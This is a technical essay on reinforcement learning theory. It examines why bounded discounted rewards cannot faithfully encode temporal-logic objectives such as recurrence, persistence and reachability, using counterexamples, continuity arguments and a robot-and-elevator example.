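An engineer might well prefer the wobbly controller, since a pendulum that is upright 99.9% of the time is arguably more useful than one with a 5% chance of never being upright. That is a reason to doubt that persistence was the right objective for the pendulum, but the reward still doesn't express persistence. For some systems, the designer specifically wants to rule out a controller that fails once every hundred steps forever.

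### The Rabin reward

These examples look obvious in hindsight, but they weren't obvious to people designing rewards. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) proposed a general method for turning any LTL objective into a discounted reward, with a theorem that the method works when γ is large enough.

The recipe uses a Rabin automaton, a deterministic automaton with a list of pairs (G, B), where G is a set of good states and B a set of bad ones. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. Recurrence (GF g) and persistence (FG g) each need a single pair, and in both cases the good states are those that record g. B is empty for recurrence and contains all the other states for persistence.

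Sadigh and colleagues build the product MDP for an objective and treat each pair (G, B) separately. A state in G earns a positive reward, a state in B earns a negative one and any other state earns 0. A learner finds an optimal policy for each pair. They then check which of these policies satisfies the objective by examining the sets of states that each policy keeps revisiting.

The theorem states that if some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1 in an environment, then there is a pair, along with thresholds for γ and the penalty, such that beyond both thresholds every optimal policy for that pair's reward also satisfies the objective with probability 1. Intuitively, a γ close to 1 makes it worthwhile to visit G forever, while a large penalty makes it not worthwhile to keep returning to B. Because the thresholds may depend on the environment, this guarantee is weaker than that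 of an optimality-preserving translation.

Sadigh and colleagues also reported encouraging results in two case studies. In a 5 × 5 grid, an agent had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and never enter region C. With γ = 0.98 and rewards of 500 and −500, it learned a satisfactory policy. The second study simulated a road network with two sets of traffic lights, where the objective required two queues to eventually stay short enough to accept incoming traffic and two others to become short infinitely often. The learned controller often achieved this. They proved no theorem for objectives that no policy can satisfy with certainty, but left open the conjecture that, with suitable weights, the method would find the policy most likely to satisfy the objective.

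### Two counterexamples to the theorem

Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem with two tiny grids. The first has four cells in a square. The agent starts in one corner, and the diagonally opposite corner is forbidden. One neighbor of the starting cell has the label g₀ and the other has the label g₁. The objective is

(FG g₀ or FG g₁), and never enter the forbidden cell.

In each cell the agent can rest, which keeps it where it is, or go, which takes it to the other cell in the same row with probability p and to the other cell in the same column with probability 1 − p. The solution is to go once and then rest forever. This succeeds with probability 1 because resting forever in either neighbor satisfies the objective.

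The Rabin automaton for this objective has two pairs, one for each neighbor, and the recipe rewards only one of them at a time. Suppose it rewards the neighbor in the same row. The agent goes, and with probability p it arrives there and rests. With probability 1 − p it lands in the other neighbor, where resting would satisfy the objective but earns nothing. So the agent goes again. With probability 1 − p it returns to the start and can retry, and with probability p it enters the forbidden cell. Its probability x of success satisfies

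x = p + (1 − p)² x, which gives x = p/(1 − (1 − p)²) = 1/(2 − p).

If the recipe rewards the neighbor in the same column instead, p and 1 − p swap, and the success probability changes from 1/(2 − p) to 1/(1 + p). Both probabilities are 2/3 at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.9 the first is 0.91 and the second is 0.53. Neither reaches 1 for any p strictly between 0 and 1, although an obvious policy succeeds every time. Increasing γ or the penalty does not change either probability.

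The mistake in the proof is in the order of quantifiers. Sadigh and colleagues correctly define success with probability 1 to mean that almost every run satisfies some pair, which can differ from run to run. But they rely on a proposition, whose proof they omit, that all runs of a successful policy satisfy the same pair. In the grid, some successful runs satisfy the pair for g₀ and the others the pair for g₁.

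This grid is a sound refutation of the theorem, but it is weak evidence about discounting. The trouble comes from splitting an "or" into separate rewards, and it would remain under a long-run average. Nor does it say anything against rewarding GF g or FG g alone, since each needs only one pair. In this grid, a reward of 1 for being in either neighbor would even work. (It isn't a general solution, because in other environments an agent could earn it by alternating between g₀ and g₁ forever, which violates the objective.)

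The other grid is more relevant, because its objective needs only one pair and B is empty. The agent has to visit green cells infinitely often and never enter a blue one. At the start it has two actions:

- Action a allows it to satisfy the objective with probability 1.
- Action b leads with probability p to a green cell, where the agent can stay and collect rewards twice as often as it could after action a. With probability 1 − p it leads to a blue cell, and the objective fails for good.

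If p is above 1/2, the gamble has the higher average reward, and for large γ it also has the higher discounted return. With p = 0.9, an optimal agent fails one time in ten when it could have succeeded every time. This example has the same structure as the patrol and the jump, but the frequencies differ by a factor of two instead of ten. It also refutes the conjecture for large γ, because objectives that can be satisfied with certainty are a special case of those the conjecture covers.

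The error in the proof is different here. The proof starts with a supposedly optimal policy that sometimes gets stuck without further rewards. Its argument is that a successful policy would have a higher return from a state where this one is stuck. But no policy has a positive return from the blue cell. The successful policy is better only because it never goes there, so comparing returns from the blue cell can't show that it is better.

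This grid could be repaired by having the automaton count the state it enters after a blue cell as bad, which wouldn't change the set of runs it accepts. The failed gamble would then incur a penalty on every step, and a large enough penalty would make action a optimal. But this works only because the label "blue" identifies the failure. After the robot falls down the stairwell, it sees only more steps without g, which look the same as the steps between two visits on its patrol. Penalizing all of those steps only rescales the reward, which makes no difference. A reward with memory could penalize only gaps longer than nine steps, but in another environment a successful patrol might take twenty steps between visits.

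Hahn and colleagues concluded that rewards shouldn't add up visits. In their construction, each visit instead has a small chance of ending the run in success.

### Can γ = 1 save the reward?

A related approach replaces the Rabin automaton with a Büchi automaton that makes at most a limited number of nondeterministic choices. This removes the choice between pairs, so the four-cell grid is no longer a problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) uses such an automaton and gives a constant positive reward for progress through its accepting sets. For a single recurrence objective, this rewards every visit, so the conflict between frequency and probability remains.

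In an appendix they reply to Hahn and colleagues by working through such a conflict. Going left gives a certain visit on every third step. Going right gives a visit on every step with probability 1 − ν, and otherwise none. They calculate that left has the higher return exactly when

γ²/(1 + γ + γ²) > 1 − ν.

If the gamble succeeds 30% of the time, any γ above about 0.903 gives the right choice. But the left-hand side stays below 1/3 for every γ below 1, so the agent always prefers a gamble that succeeds at least a third of the time. Hasanbeig and colleagues accept that in some cases no γ below 1 is enough, but reply that their algorithm also allows γ = 1 because it learns in episodes.

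At γ = 1 both sums grow without limit, so the paper compares finite versions and concludes that going left is better by a factor of 1/(1 − ν). This comparison is unfair because each sum contains n possible rewards, which take 3n steps to collect on the left but only n on the right. Over the same number of steps, going left earns an average of 1/3 per step and going right earns 1 − ν. With ν = 0.1, these averages are 0.33 and 0.9, so an agent that learns from long episodes of a fixed length would still gamble by going right.

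Later work supports Hahn and colleagues. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (Xuan and Wang, 2024) lists both the Rabin reward and the constant Büchi reward with a constant discount factor as technically flawed. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes a software tool for testing such rewards against a model checker. The tool still includes the Rabin reward, with a warning that it may produce suboptimal policies.

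## A proof from continuity

The counterexamples in small environments mostly apply to rewards that depend only on whether g holds now, so a designer could avoid each one with a more elaborate reward. A single argument applies to every bounded reward that depends only on the labels so far, including rewards that count visits, time the gaps between them or use the entire history. It works because runs that agree for a long time have nearly the same discounted return, while every finite beginning of a run can still lead to success or to failure.

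### Runs that agree for a long time

Only labels matter here, so we treat a run as its sequence of labels, beginning with the label of the starting state. The reward for a step can depend in any way on the labels up to and including that of the state the step reaches, but it must lie between Rmin and Rmax. Reward machines are the special case in which finite memory is enough to compute the reward. D(x) denotes the discounted return of a run x.

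*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) defines the distance between two runs as 2^(−n), where n is the number of labels they share before they first differ. Runs that share their first ten labels are thus at most about 0.001 apart. A score for runs is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance ε, there is a number H such that any two runs sharing their first H labels have scores within ε. D has this property because the tail bound shrinks to zero as H grows and is the same for every pair of runs.

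Yang and colleagues use continuity to prove that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from finitely many samples. Boker and Lehtinen (2021), in *History Determinism vs. Good for Gameness in Quantitative Automata*, use it to classify sets of runs. They point out that the long-run average isn't continuous, so the argument below doesn't apply to average reward.

Under GF g, a run scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. This score is discontinuous at every run, because any finite prefix, however long, can continue with g forever and succeed, or with "not g" forever and fail. The successful runs and the failed runs are therefore both dense, meaning that every run has runs of both kinds arbitrarily close to it. The same two continuations work for FG g.

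No discounted return D approximates success with a smaller worst-case error than the constant 1/2 does. Runs close enough to any run x all have returns close to D(x), but some of them have success score 0 and others 1, so D is off by at least about 1/2 on at least one of them.

### Ranking runs

Suppose that every successful run has at least as high a return as every failed run. It follows that all runs have the same return:

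1. Take any two runs x and y.
2. Let x_n follow x for n steps and then have g forever. It succeeds.
3. Let y_n follow y for n steps and then never have g again. It fails, so D(x_n) ≥ D(y_n).
4. As n grows, D(x_n) approaches D(x) and D(y_n) approaches D(y), so D(x) ≥ D(y).
5. Exchanging x and y gives D(y) ≥ D(x), so the two returns are equal.

A reward that gives every run the same return makes every policy optimal, including policies that always fail. Any other bounded reward on labels gives some failed run a higher return than some successful one.

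Discounted reward fails to express GF g because it orders sequences of visits incorrectly, not because it loses information about the distant future. With γ = 1/3 and a reward of 1 per visit, two different sequences of visits always have different returns, since the first step on which they differ outweighs everything after it. Someone who knew the exact return could therefore reconstruct every visit and check whether they ever stop. But a maximizing agent responds only to which return is larger.

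### Two branches

Even if the reward ranks some runs wrongly, the optimal policy may still be correct, because the agent might never have to choose between those runs. The next step is to build an environment where it must choose between them.

Suppose two runs x and y start with the same label and D(x) < D(y). Write d for the difference between their returns, and choose n large enough that the tail bound is below d/2. The agent starts in a state with the shared first label and has two actions:

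- Going left leads through n states with the next n labels of x, and then to a state where g holds, which the agent can never leave.
- Going right leads through n states with the next n labels of y, and then to a state where g does not hold, which the agent can never leave.

Going left satisfies both GF g and FG g, and going right violates both. The left branch agrees with x for n steps, so its return is less than D(x) + d/2. The right branch agrees with y for n steps, so its return is more than D(y) − d/2. These two bounds are equal, so going right is the only optimal choice, even though it is certain to fail and going left is certain to succeed. The environment has 2n + 3 states and no randomness.

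This argument assumed that two runs with the same first label have different returns. A reward might instead depend only on the first label, for example by giving 1 at the first step if the starting state has label g. The agent can't choose its starting state, so all its policies then have the same return in any given environment. If it can either keep g true forever or make g false forever, making g false is therefore optimal. So for every γ and every bounded reward on labels, some finite deterministic environment has an optimal policy that fails the objective even though another policy would achieve it.

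If each visit to g earns a reward of 1, x never visits g, and y visits it on every step, the recipe reproduces the delay example with the two chargers. At γ = 0.99, the branches are 69 steps long, and going left returns 49.98 while going right returns 50.02.

The recipe also handles rewards that are harder to analyze by hand. Suppose the designer penalizes long gaps between visits to g with a reward that needs memory, giving −1 for every step after the ninth in a row without a visit and 0 otherwise. A run that never visits g has a return of −91.4 and a run that visits g at every step has a return of 0, so n = 78 is enough. Going left gives 78 steps without g followed by g forever, for a return of −45.7. Going right gives 78 visits and then none, for a return of −41.7. The agent therefore goes right and incurs infinitely many later penalties to avoid 69 early ones.

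### Where the proof stops

Boundedness is essential. Without it, a designer can cancel the discount by making later rewards larger. Number the steps from 0, and suppose that a visit at step t, when the previous visit was at step k, earns

( 1/(k + 1) − 1/(t + 1) ) / γ^t,

with 1 in place of 1/(k + 1) for the first visit. The factor γ^t cancels, and the remaining terms telescope. A run whose last visit is at step T returns 1 − 1/(T + 1), and a run that keeps visiting forever returns 1. So the successful runs are exactly the ones with the highest return. The cost is enormous rewards: at γ = 0.99, a visit at step 2,000 after one at step 1,000 earns about 268,000. Randomness also still causes trouble. A policy that always makes its last visit at step 999 returns 0.999, while one that visits forever with probability 0.95 and otherwise never visits returns only 0.95.

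Eventual discounting, the scheme of Voloshin and colleagues that applies γ only at visits, avoids the continuity argument in a different way. Its rewards are bounded, but a first visit adds 1 to the return however late it happens. Two runs can therefore agree for any given number of steps and still have returns that differ by at least 1, so the return is not continuous.

As in the delay example, a discount factor chosen after the environment may still work. A designer who saw the states, rather than only their labels, could also reward the agent for going left. The proof does not cover such rewards, even if the transition probabilities are still unknown.

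### Open and closed sets

Automata theorists reach the same boundary by classifying sets of runs. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) explains the classification with a "ghost monitor", an imaginary device that watches a run and tracks every verdict that is still possible. Both verdicts on GF g stay possible forever, whereas the range of possible values for a discounted return shrinks toward a single number.

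A set of runs is open if, for every run in the set, some finite prefix guarantees membership. It is closed if, for every run outside the set, some finite prefix rules out membership. Reachability, F g, is open, and safety, G g, is closed. Open and closed sets form the first level of the Borel hierarchy, which sorts sets by how many rounds of infinite unions and intersections are needed to build them.

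Every threshold on a discounted return gives a first-level set. If a run's return falls short of a threshold v, then after enough steps the remaining reward can't make up the difference, so a finite prefix already rules out reaching v. The set of runs with a return of at least v is therefore closed, and by the same reasoning the set with a return above v is open. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) prove this for integer rewards and rational thresholds in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*. They also prove that "at most" and "equal to" give closed sets, and that "below" and "different from" give open ones. Boker and colleagues prove more generally that a score is uniformly continuous exactly when a finite prefix eventually rules out each false lower or upper bound.

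Recurrence and persistence belong to the second level. Recurrence, GF g, is the intersection, over all i, of the open sets "g holds at some step after i". Persistence, FG g, is the union, over all i, of the closed sets "g holds at every step from i on". Neither objective is open or closed. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the limit superior and limit inferior, which generalize the two objectives, are complete for this level, meaning that nothing at this level is harder in this sense.

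No threshold can separate successful runs from unsuccessful ones, because both are dense. Every run is arbitrarily close to a successful one, so a closed set that contains all successful runs must contain every run. No finite prefix guarantees success, so an open set that contains only successful runs must be empty.

For γ = 0.99, the table gives a suitable threshold for each objective that has one. These thresholds do not account for the starting state's label, because no step leads to that state.

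| Objective | Kind of set | Reward | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| g within 50 steps | open and closed | 1 for the first visit, if within 50 steps | return at least 0.6 |
| F g | open | 1 per visit | return above 0 |
| G g | closed | 1 per visit | return at least 100 |
| GF g | second level | none works | – |
| FG g | second level | none works | – |

This classification is about runs, so it is weaker evidence about learning than the two-branch environment is. An agent may behave correctly in a particular environment even though no threshold separates all successful runs from all failed ones.

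### Thresholds and finite automata

An automaton with a single state recognizes GF g, while some thresholds on discounted sums are too complicated for any finite automaton. So complexity does not explain why a discounted sum cannot express GF g.

A set of runs is called ω-regular if a finite Büchi automaton can recognize it, and every LTL objective is ω-regular. Chatterjee and colleagues consider runs made of the letters a and b, with a reward of 1 for each a. They prove that the set of runs whose discounted sum is at least 1 is not ω-regular for any rational discount factor between 1/2 and 1.

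The case γ = 2/3 shows the idea. Let the need be the return a run still requires to reach the threshold, measured so that an a on the next step is worth 1. The need starts at 1. Each step subtracts 1 if the letter is a and then divides by 2/3. Now choose b first, and after that choose a whenever the need is above 1 and b otherwise. The need becomes

3/2, 3/4, 9/8, 3/16, 9/32, …

and it always stays above 0 and below 3, the most that the remaining letters can provide. The denominator doubles on every step, so the need never repeats. A finite automaton can only distinguish finitely many cases, so it would eventually have to treat two different needs p < q alike. But some continuation is worth exactly p, because every value from 0 to 3 is possible when γ = 2/3. That continuation meets the threshold in one case and misses it in the other.

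Bansal and colleagues state that, for integer rewards, a threshold gives an ω-regular set exactly when 1/γ is an integer. If 1/γ is an integer and the threshold is 0, the need is always an integer, and only finitely many integers lie in the range where the outcome is undecided. *Characterizing Omega-Regularity through Finite-Memory Determinacy of Games on Infinite Graphs* (Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove, 2023) gives an exception for small rewards. For a threshold of 0 and integer rewards from −k to k, the set is also ω-regular if k < 1/γ − 1. With γ = 0.4 and rewards of −1, 0 and 1, the first nonzero reward outweighs everything after it, so an automaton only has to remember its sign. For γ = 0.99, neither condition holds unless every reward is 0.

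Neither class contains the other, because some threshold sets are not ω-regular and some ω-regular sets, including GF g and FG g, are not threshold sets. Chatterjee and colleagues cite their own earlier work for the second claim, which follows from density in the case of GF g and FG g.

They also study isolated thresholds, where no run has a return within some distance ε of the threshold. A designer might reasonably want this margin because it makes small errors in the rewards harmless. Changing every reward by at most η changes the return by at most η/(1 − γ). Chatterjee and colleagues prove that an isolated threshold on a discounted sum always gives an ω-regular set, but their proof shows that the set is of a very limited kind. Whether a run belongs to it depends only on the rewards within the effective horizon for a tolerance of ε, because later rewards cannot move the return across the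 threshold.

Requiring a margin therefore excludes every objective without a deadline, even reachability. In the table, only "g within 50 steps" has a deadline. A run that first visits g after a million steps satisfies F g, but its return is barely above 0. If every step without g earned −0.001 instead of 0, that run's return could be well below 0, and the old threshold would classify it as a failure.

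### A duty that costs almost nothing

A designer could impose the objective as a separate constraint instead of encoding it in the reward, and then seek the highest discounted return among policies that satisfy it. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this approach with a small example. At each step the agent chooses a or b, earning 1 for a and 0 for b, and it must choose b infinitely often.

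With γ = 0.99, choosing a forever returns 100 but violates the objective. Choosing a for 917 steps and b forever after satisfies it and returns more than 99.99. Switching later brings the return closer to 100. But any run that contains a b returns less than 100, so every policy that satisfies the objective returns less than 100, and another that switches late enough returns more. Therefore no policy is best among those that satisfy the objective, even if policies may use unlimited memory.

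Continuity and density explain this beyond the particular reward. If the agent can choose every label freely, it can follow the best unrestricted run for as long as it likes and then start visiting g forever. So for any bounded reward on labels, a recurrence objective lowers the highest return the agent can approach by exactly nothing. (It can have a real cost in other environments, for instance if the only route to g closes after the first step.)

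For every tolerance above 0, some policies with returns within that tolerance of 100 choose b infinitely often and others never choose it. So if we know only that a learner's return is within 0.01 of the best, we can't tell whether it fulfills the duty.

The problem also affects computation. When the environment is known, Hahn and colleagues first remove every action that would lower the probability of satisfying the objective, then use linear programming to maximize the discounted return over the remaining actions. In the a/b example they remove nothing, since choosing a never prevents the agent from choosing b later. The resulting policy is therefore to choose a at every step. They suggest that the agent either follow this policy until the remaining reward is negligible and then switch to one that satisfies the objective, or switch with a small probability on each step. With a switching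 probability of one in a million, the agent satisfies the objective with probability 1 and has an expected return of about 99.99.

Bansal and colleagues avoid the missing optimum by requiring only that the return reach a target. With γ = 1/2, the highest possible return in the a/b example is 2. The agent can meet a target of 1.9 by choosing a five times, which returns 1.9375, and then b forever. When 1/γ is an integer, an automaton can check the target, and they combine it with an automaton for the temporal objective into a single game. But 1/γ can be an integer only if γ is 1/2 or less, far below the values around 0.99 in the examples above.

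## A theorem in which only the transition probabilities vary

The continuity proof needs a new environment for each reward, and the environment gets larger as the effective horizon grows. It therefore doesn't cover a designer who knows the states in advance and can give each one its own reward before choosing γ. Theorem 1 of Alur and colleagues shows that even when the designer knows everything except the transition probabilities, discounted reward still fails in an environment with only four states. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), Le and colleagues call this impossibility well known.

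### Jump or wait

Alur and colleagues use numbered states, but the environment is easier to follow as a story. A robot's goal is to reach a charger, where it will then stay. It can jump across a stairwell or wait for an elevator.

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | jump | the robot lands at the charger with probability p and otherwise falls |
| Start | wait | the robot goes to the elevator lobby |
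| Lobby | only one | with probability h the elevator takes the robot to the charger, otherwise the robot stays in the lobby |
| Charger | only one | the robot stays forever |
| Bottom of the stairwell | only one | the robot stays forever |

Only the charger has the label g. (In the paper's notation, p is p₁ and h is 1 − p₃. A third parameter, p₂, is the probability that waiting gets the robot to the lobby at all, and the proof sets it to 1.)

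If h is above 0, the elevator eventually arrives with probability 1, so waiting succeeds. If h is 0, the elevator is broken and waiting never succeeds.

The theorem is that for every reward machine and every γ below 1, there are transition probabilities for which some reward-optimal policy is not optimal for reaching the charger. Alur and colleagues point out that their proof does not rely on the machine's memory being finite, so it also covers any reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the entire history. Therefore, no translation from reachability to discounted reward can preserve optimality.

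### From reachability to recurrence and persistence

Alur and colleagues state the theorem for F g and mention that a small change to the proof covers safety. They don't extend it to GF g or FG g, but the extension follows from their environment. In their figure, the only edge out of the goal state is a loop with probability 1, so a run that reaches the goal stays there and satisfies F g, GF g and FG g. A run that never reaches the goal violates all three. Each policy therefore satisfies the three objectives with equal probability, so the same policies are optimal for all three and the theorem holds for each.

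The paper's formal definition of an environment allows every action in every state, but the figure has only one action outside the start. A footnote suggests adding a dead state, which the agent enters if it takes the missing action. The robot could then leave the charger, which would satisfy F g but violate the other two objectives. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) has a simpler repair in its version of the environment, where both actions have the same effect everywhere outside the start. The reward might still differ between the two actions, but the proof works if "the return of staying in a state" means the highest return from any choice of actions there.

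Recurrence is usually reduced to reachability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best probability of meeting an objective such as recurrence equals the best probability of reaching a state from which success is certain, so an algorithm for reachability can also be used for recurrence. But an impossibility result for reachability carries over to recurrence only if reachability is a special case of recurrence, which it is when the agent never leaves the goal after reaching it.

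### Paying only at the charger

Suppose each step that ends at the charger earns 1 and every other step earns 0. Jumping returns p/(1 − γ). If the robot waits, it earns nothing until the elevator arrives, which happens on the k-th step in the lobby with probability h(1 − h)^(k−1). The expected return of waiting is then

(1/(1 − γ)) · Σ h(1 − h)^(k−1) γ^k = (1/(1 − γ)) · γh/(1 − γ + γh).

The last fraction is the expected value of γ^k. It is also the probability that the elevator would arrive before the robot broke down if the robot had a 1 − γ chance of breaking down on each step. So maximizing this reward means comparing p with that probability, while the objective requires comparing p with 1.

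With p = 0.9, the robot jumps if

h < 9(1 − γ)/γ.

For γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 1/11, or about 0.091, so the robot jumps whenever the average wait is longer than 11 steps. At h = 0.001, jumping returns 90 and waiting returns about 9, although waiting always succeeds and jumping fails one time in ten.

To make the robot wait at h = 0.001, γ has to be above about 0.99989. For general p and h, the condition is

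1/(1 − γ) > 1 + (p/(1 − p)) · (1/h).

For the robot to refuse the jump, the time scale 1/(1 − γ) has to exceed the average wait multiplied by the odds of a successful jump, plus one step. This threshold rises as the jump gets safer. For an average wait of 1,000 steps, it is 9,001 steps when p = 0.9 and 99,001 steps when p = 0.99.

The table gives the average wait, in steps, above which the robot jumps.

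| γ | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 111 | 10.1 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 1,111 | 101 |

Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the p = 0.5 case, noting that for any γ, a small enough h makes waiting suboptimal. But this rules out only one reward function, and a designer who can see the states might also reward the robot for waiting.

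Suppose each step that ends in the lobby gives a reward of 0.95. With γ = 0.99, waiting now returns at least 95 however slow the elevator is, so the robot correctly waits rather than take a jump with p = 0.9. But it also waits when the elevator is broken, and so stays in the lobby forever. And if p = 0.97, jumping returns 97, so the robot still jumps when the average wait is longer than about 149 steps. Raising the lobby reward makes the robot more likely to wait for a broken elevator, and lowering it makes the robot more likely to jump when it should wait.

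### The proof for every reward

Shifting all rewards by a constant or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, so we can assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let V be the return of jumping and then staying at the charger forever, and let W be the return of staying in the lobby forever. The proof picks p and h after seeing the reward and γ:

1. Start with p = 1 and h = 0, so that jumping always succeeds and waiting always fails. If W were at least V, waiting would be reward-optimal. So a suitable reward must have V ≥ W + ε for some ε > 0.
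2. Choose t large enough that γ^t/(1 − γ) ≤ ε/2. A run that stays in the lobby for at least t steps then returns at most W + ε/2, whatever happens afterwards.
3. Make h positive, but small enough that 1 − (1 − h)^t ≤ (ε/8)(1 − γ). The left-hand side is the probability that the elevator arrives within t steps. No run returns more than 1/(1 − γ), so these early arrivals add at most ε/8, and the expected return of waiting is at most W + 5ε/8.
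4. Lower p to 1 − (ε/4)(1 − γ). This costs the jump at most ε/4, so its expected return is at least V − ε/4, which is at least W + 3ε/4.

Jumping now has the higher return by at least ε/8, so it is the only reward-optimal policy. It fails with probability 1 − p, while waiting succeeds with probability 1.

If only the charger gives a reward and γ = 0.99, then V = 100, W = 0 and ε = 100. The proof then gives t = 69, p = 0.75 and any h up to about 0.0019. At that h, the return is 75 for jumping and about 16 for waiting, a much larger gap than the guaranteed 12.5. If the lobby gives a reward of 0.95, then ε is only 5, and the proof gives t = 368, p = 0.9875 and an average wait of almost 59,000 steps. The direct calculation above found a failure at about 149 steps, so the proof's values are far more extreme than necessary.

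### How much the robot can lose

In the last example, the robot gives up certain success for a jump that fails only 1.25% of the time. A designer might accept that loss, but a small change to the argument makes it much larger and leaves only h unknown.

Suppose the designer knows that p = 0.5. If the elevator is broken (h = 0), the robot should jump, since waiting never succeeds. If h is above 0, it should wait. A suitable reward therefore has to give waiting a lower return than jumping at h = 0 and a higher return at every h > 0. But the return of waiting is continuous in h, like the return of leaving home in Subramani and colleagues' two-state environment. If it is below the return of jumping at h = 0, it can't be above it for every positive h. The probability that waiting satisfies the objective is not continuous at h = 0, since it is 0 there and 1 for every positive h.

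Each wrong choice here lowers the satisfaction probability by 1/2. So no discounted reward, even one that depends on the entire history, guarantees that all its optimal policies come within, say, 0.4 of the best satisfaction probability.

Palasamudram and colleagues take the theorem to rule out translations that preserve near-optimality, as well as those that preserve exact optimality. This is correct if preserving near-optimality means that policies close enough to optimal for the reward are always close to optimal for the objective. Alur and colleagues note that this property implies exact preservation, which is impossible. The calculation with p = 0.5 also rules out a weaker property, which requires only exactly reward-optimal policies to be close to optimal for the objective.

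### Knowing which transitions are possible

When p is fixed, the difficulty is that the designer doesn't know whether the elevator works at all. If the designer knew that h was positive, they could reward the lobby as much as the charger, and the robot would wait whenever p was below 1. This solution relies on a general fact that Palasamudram and colleagues mention. The set of states that allow success with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

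A slightly different elevator defeats even a designer who knows every possible transition. When it arrives, it takes the robot to the charger with probability r and otherwise to the bottom of the stairwell. The designer knows that p, h and r are all strictly between 0 and 1, but not their values. Waiting succeeds with probability r, so the robot should wait if r > p and jump if r < p. No discounted reward achieves this:

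1. As h shrinks to zero, the return of waiting approaches the same limit for every r, because the robot spends almost all the time that matters in the lobby.
2. With r = 0.9, waiting must have a higher return than a jump with p = 1/3 and a jump with p = 2/3. With r = 0.1, it must have a lower return than both.
3. The limit is therefore neither below nor above the return of either jump, so the two jumps have equal returns.
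4. With r = 0.5, waiting must have a higher return than the first jump and a lower return than the second, which is impossible because they are equal.

The designer therefore needs some information about the sizes of the probabilities.

### Why chance matters

The continuity proof showed that discounted reward puts some runs in the wrong order under GF g and FG g. The failure for F g has a different cause, because a reward of 1 per visit ranks all of the robot's successful runs above all of its failed ones. It arises when returns are averaged across runs. A late success adds only a fraction of what an early one adds, so a policy that will probably succeed early can have a higher expected return than one that is certain to succeed late.

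Without chance, a designer who knows the number of states can choose a γ that works for recurrence. Suppose the environment is deterministic and has n states, and each visit to g earns 1. From any state where recurrence is still possible, the agent can visit g within n steps and then at least once every n steps, for a return of at least

γ^(n−1)/(1 − γ^n).

Once recurrence is impossible, the agent can visit each g-state at most once more, because a second visit would complete a loop that it could repeat forever. Its return from then on is therefore at most n. If γ is close enough to 1 for the expression above to exceed n, an optimal agent never gives up on recurrence. For four states, γ = 0.95 is enough, and for large n, γ has to be above roughly 1 − 1/n². A similar calculation covers persistence.

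This is consistent with the deterministic two-branch environment from the continuity proof, because its number of states grows with the effective horizon. In a random environment, even one with four states, the wait can be arbitrarily long, so the number of states does not limit how far ahead the agent has to look.

### Choosing γ later, or changing the environment

Theorem 1 allows a suitable γ to exist for each choice of transition probabilities. For example, with p = 0.9 and h = 0.001, rewarding only visits to the charger works at γ = 0.9999. Positive results often choose the discount factor after the environment is fixed, which is consistent with Theorem 1. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) contains a theorem that, for a given product MDP and under an extra assumption, some bound on the rewards and some discount factor, possibly 1, make the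 reward-optimal policy also maximize the probability of satisfying the Büchi condition.

The theorem also assumes that the agent learns in the original environment. A designer could instead have the agent learn in a modified simulation, so Palasamudram and colleagues overstate the theorem when they describe it as "ruling out any reduction between the two problem classes". Alur and colleagues define a step-wise sampling-based reduction, which may add states and random moves of the designer's choosing, provided that each simulated step uses at most one real step and the construction doesn't depend on the real transition probabilities. In one example, by Hahn and colleagues, each visit to g has a small chance of ending the run in success. But Chang and Bansal (2026) point out in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* that such translations are faithful only past a threshold that depends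 on the unknown probabilities.

Alur and colleagues left it open whether any step-wise reduction to discounted or average reward avoids this dependence. For discounted reward, the original elevator with p = 0.5 shows that none does. The modified environment and its reward machine have finitely many states, so there are finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on those states. For each h, at least one of them is optimal, so one policy must be optimal for a sequence of positive values of h that shrinks to 0. Every policy's discounted return is continuous in h, so this policy is also optimal at h = 0. The reduction would have to turn it into a policy for the real robot that both certainly waits, as required when h is positive, and certainly jumps, as required when h is 0, which is impossible.

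Chang and Bansal take Theorem 1 as a reason to stop discounting. Their algorithm, Quasar, is a version of Q-learning that fixes the value of the goal at 1 and of dead ends at 0, and estimates every other value with γ = 1. In the original elevator example, the value v of the lobby satisfies

v = h · 1 + (1 − h) · v,

so v = 1 for every positive h, as the objective requires. If the robot knew h and repeatedly substituted its estimate into the right-hand side, each round would multiply the error by 1 − h. At h = 0.001, halving the error takes 693 rounds, so a slow elevator slows learning but doesn't change the answer. Chang and Bansal prove that Quasar converges with probability 1 in environments where the agent can't stay forever among non-terminal states. A broken elevator violates this condition, and at h = 0 the equation becomes v = v, which every number solves. The standard repair is to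 collapse each region where the agent could stay forever into a single state, but applying it here requires knowing that the elevator will never come.

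## Sensitivity to small changes in the environment

A learner can observe that an elevator hasn't come so far, but it can never confirm that the elevator won't come. For recurrence and persistence objectives, the difference between "never" and "almost never" can change the probability of satisfaction from 0 to 1, while it hardly affects a discounted return. This mismatch leads to a separate learning-theory argument against discounted reward, based on what an agent can estimate.

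### The simulation lemma

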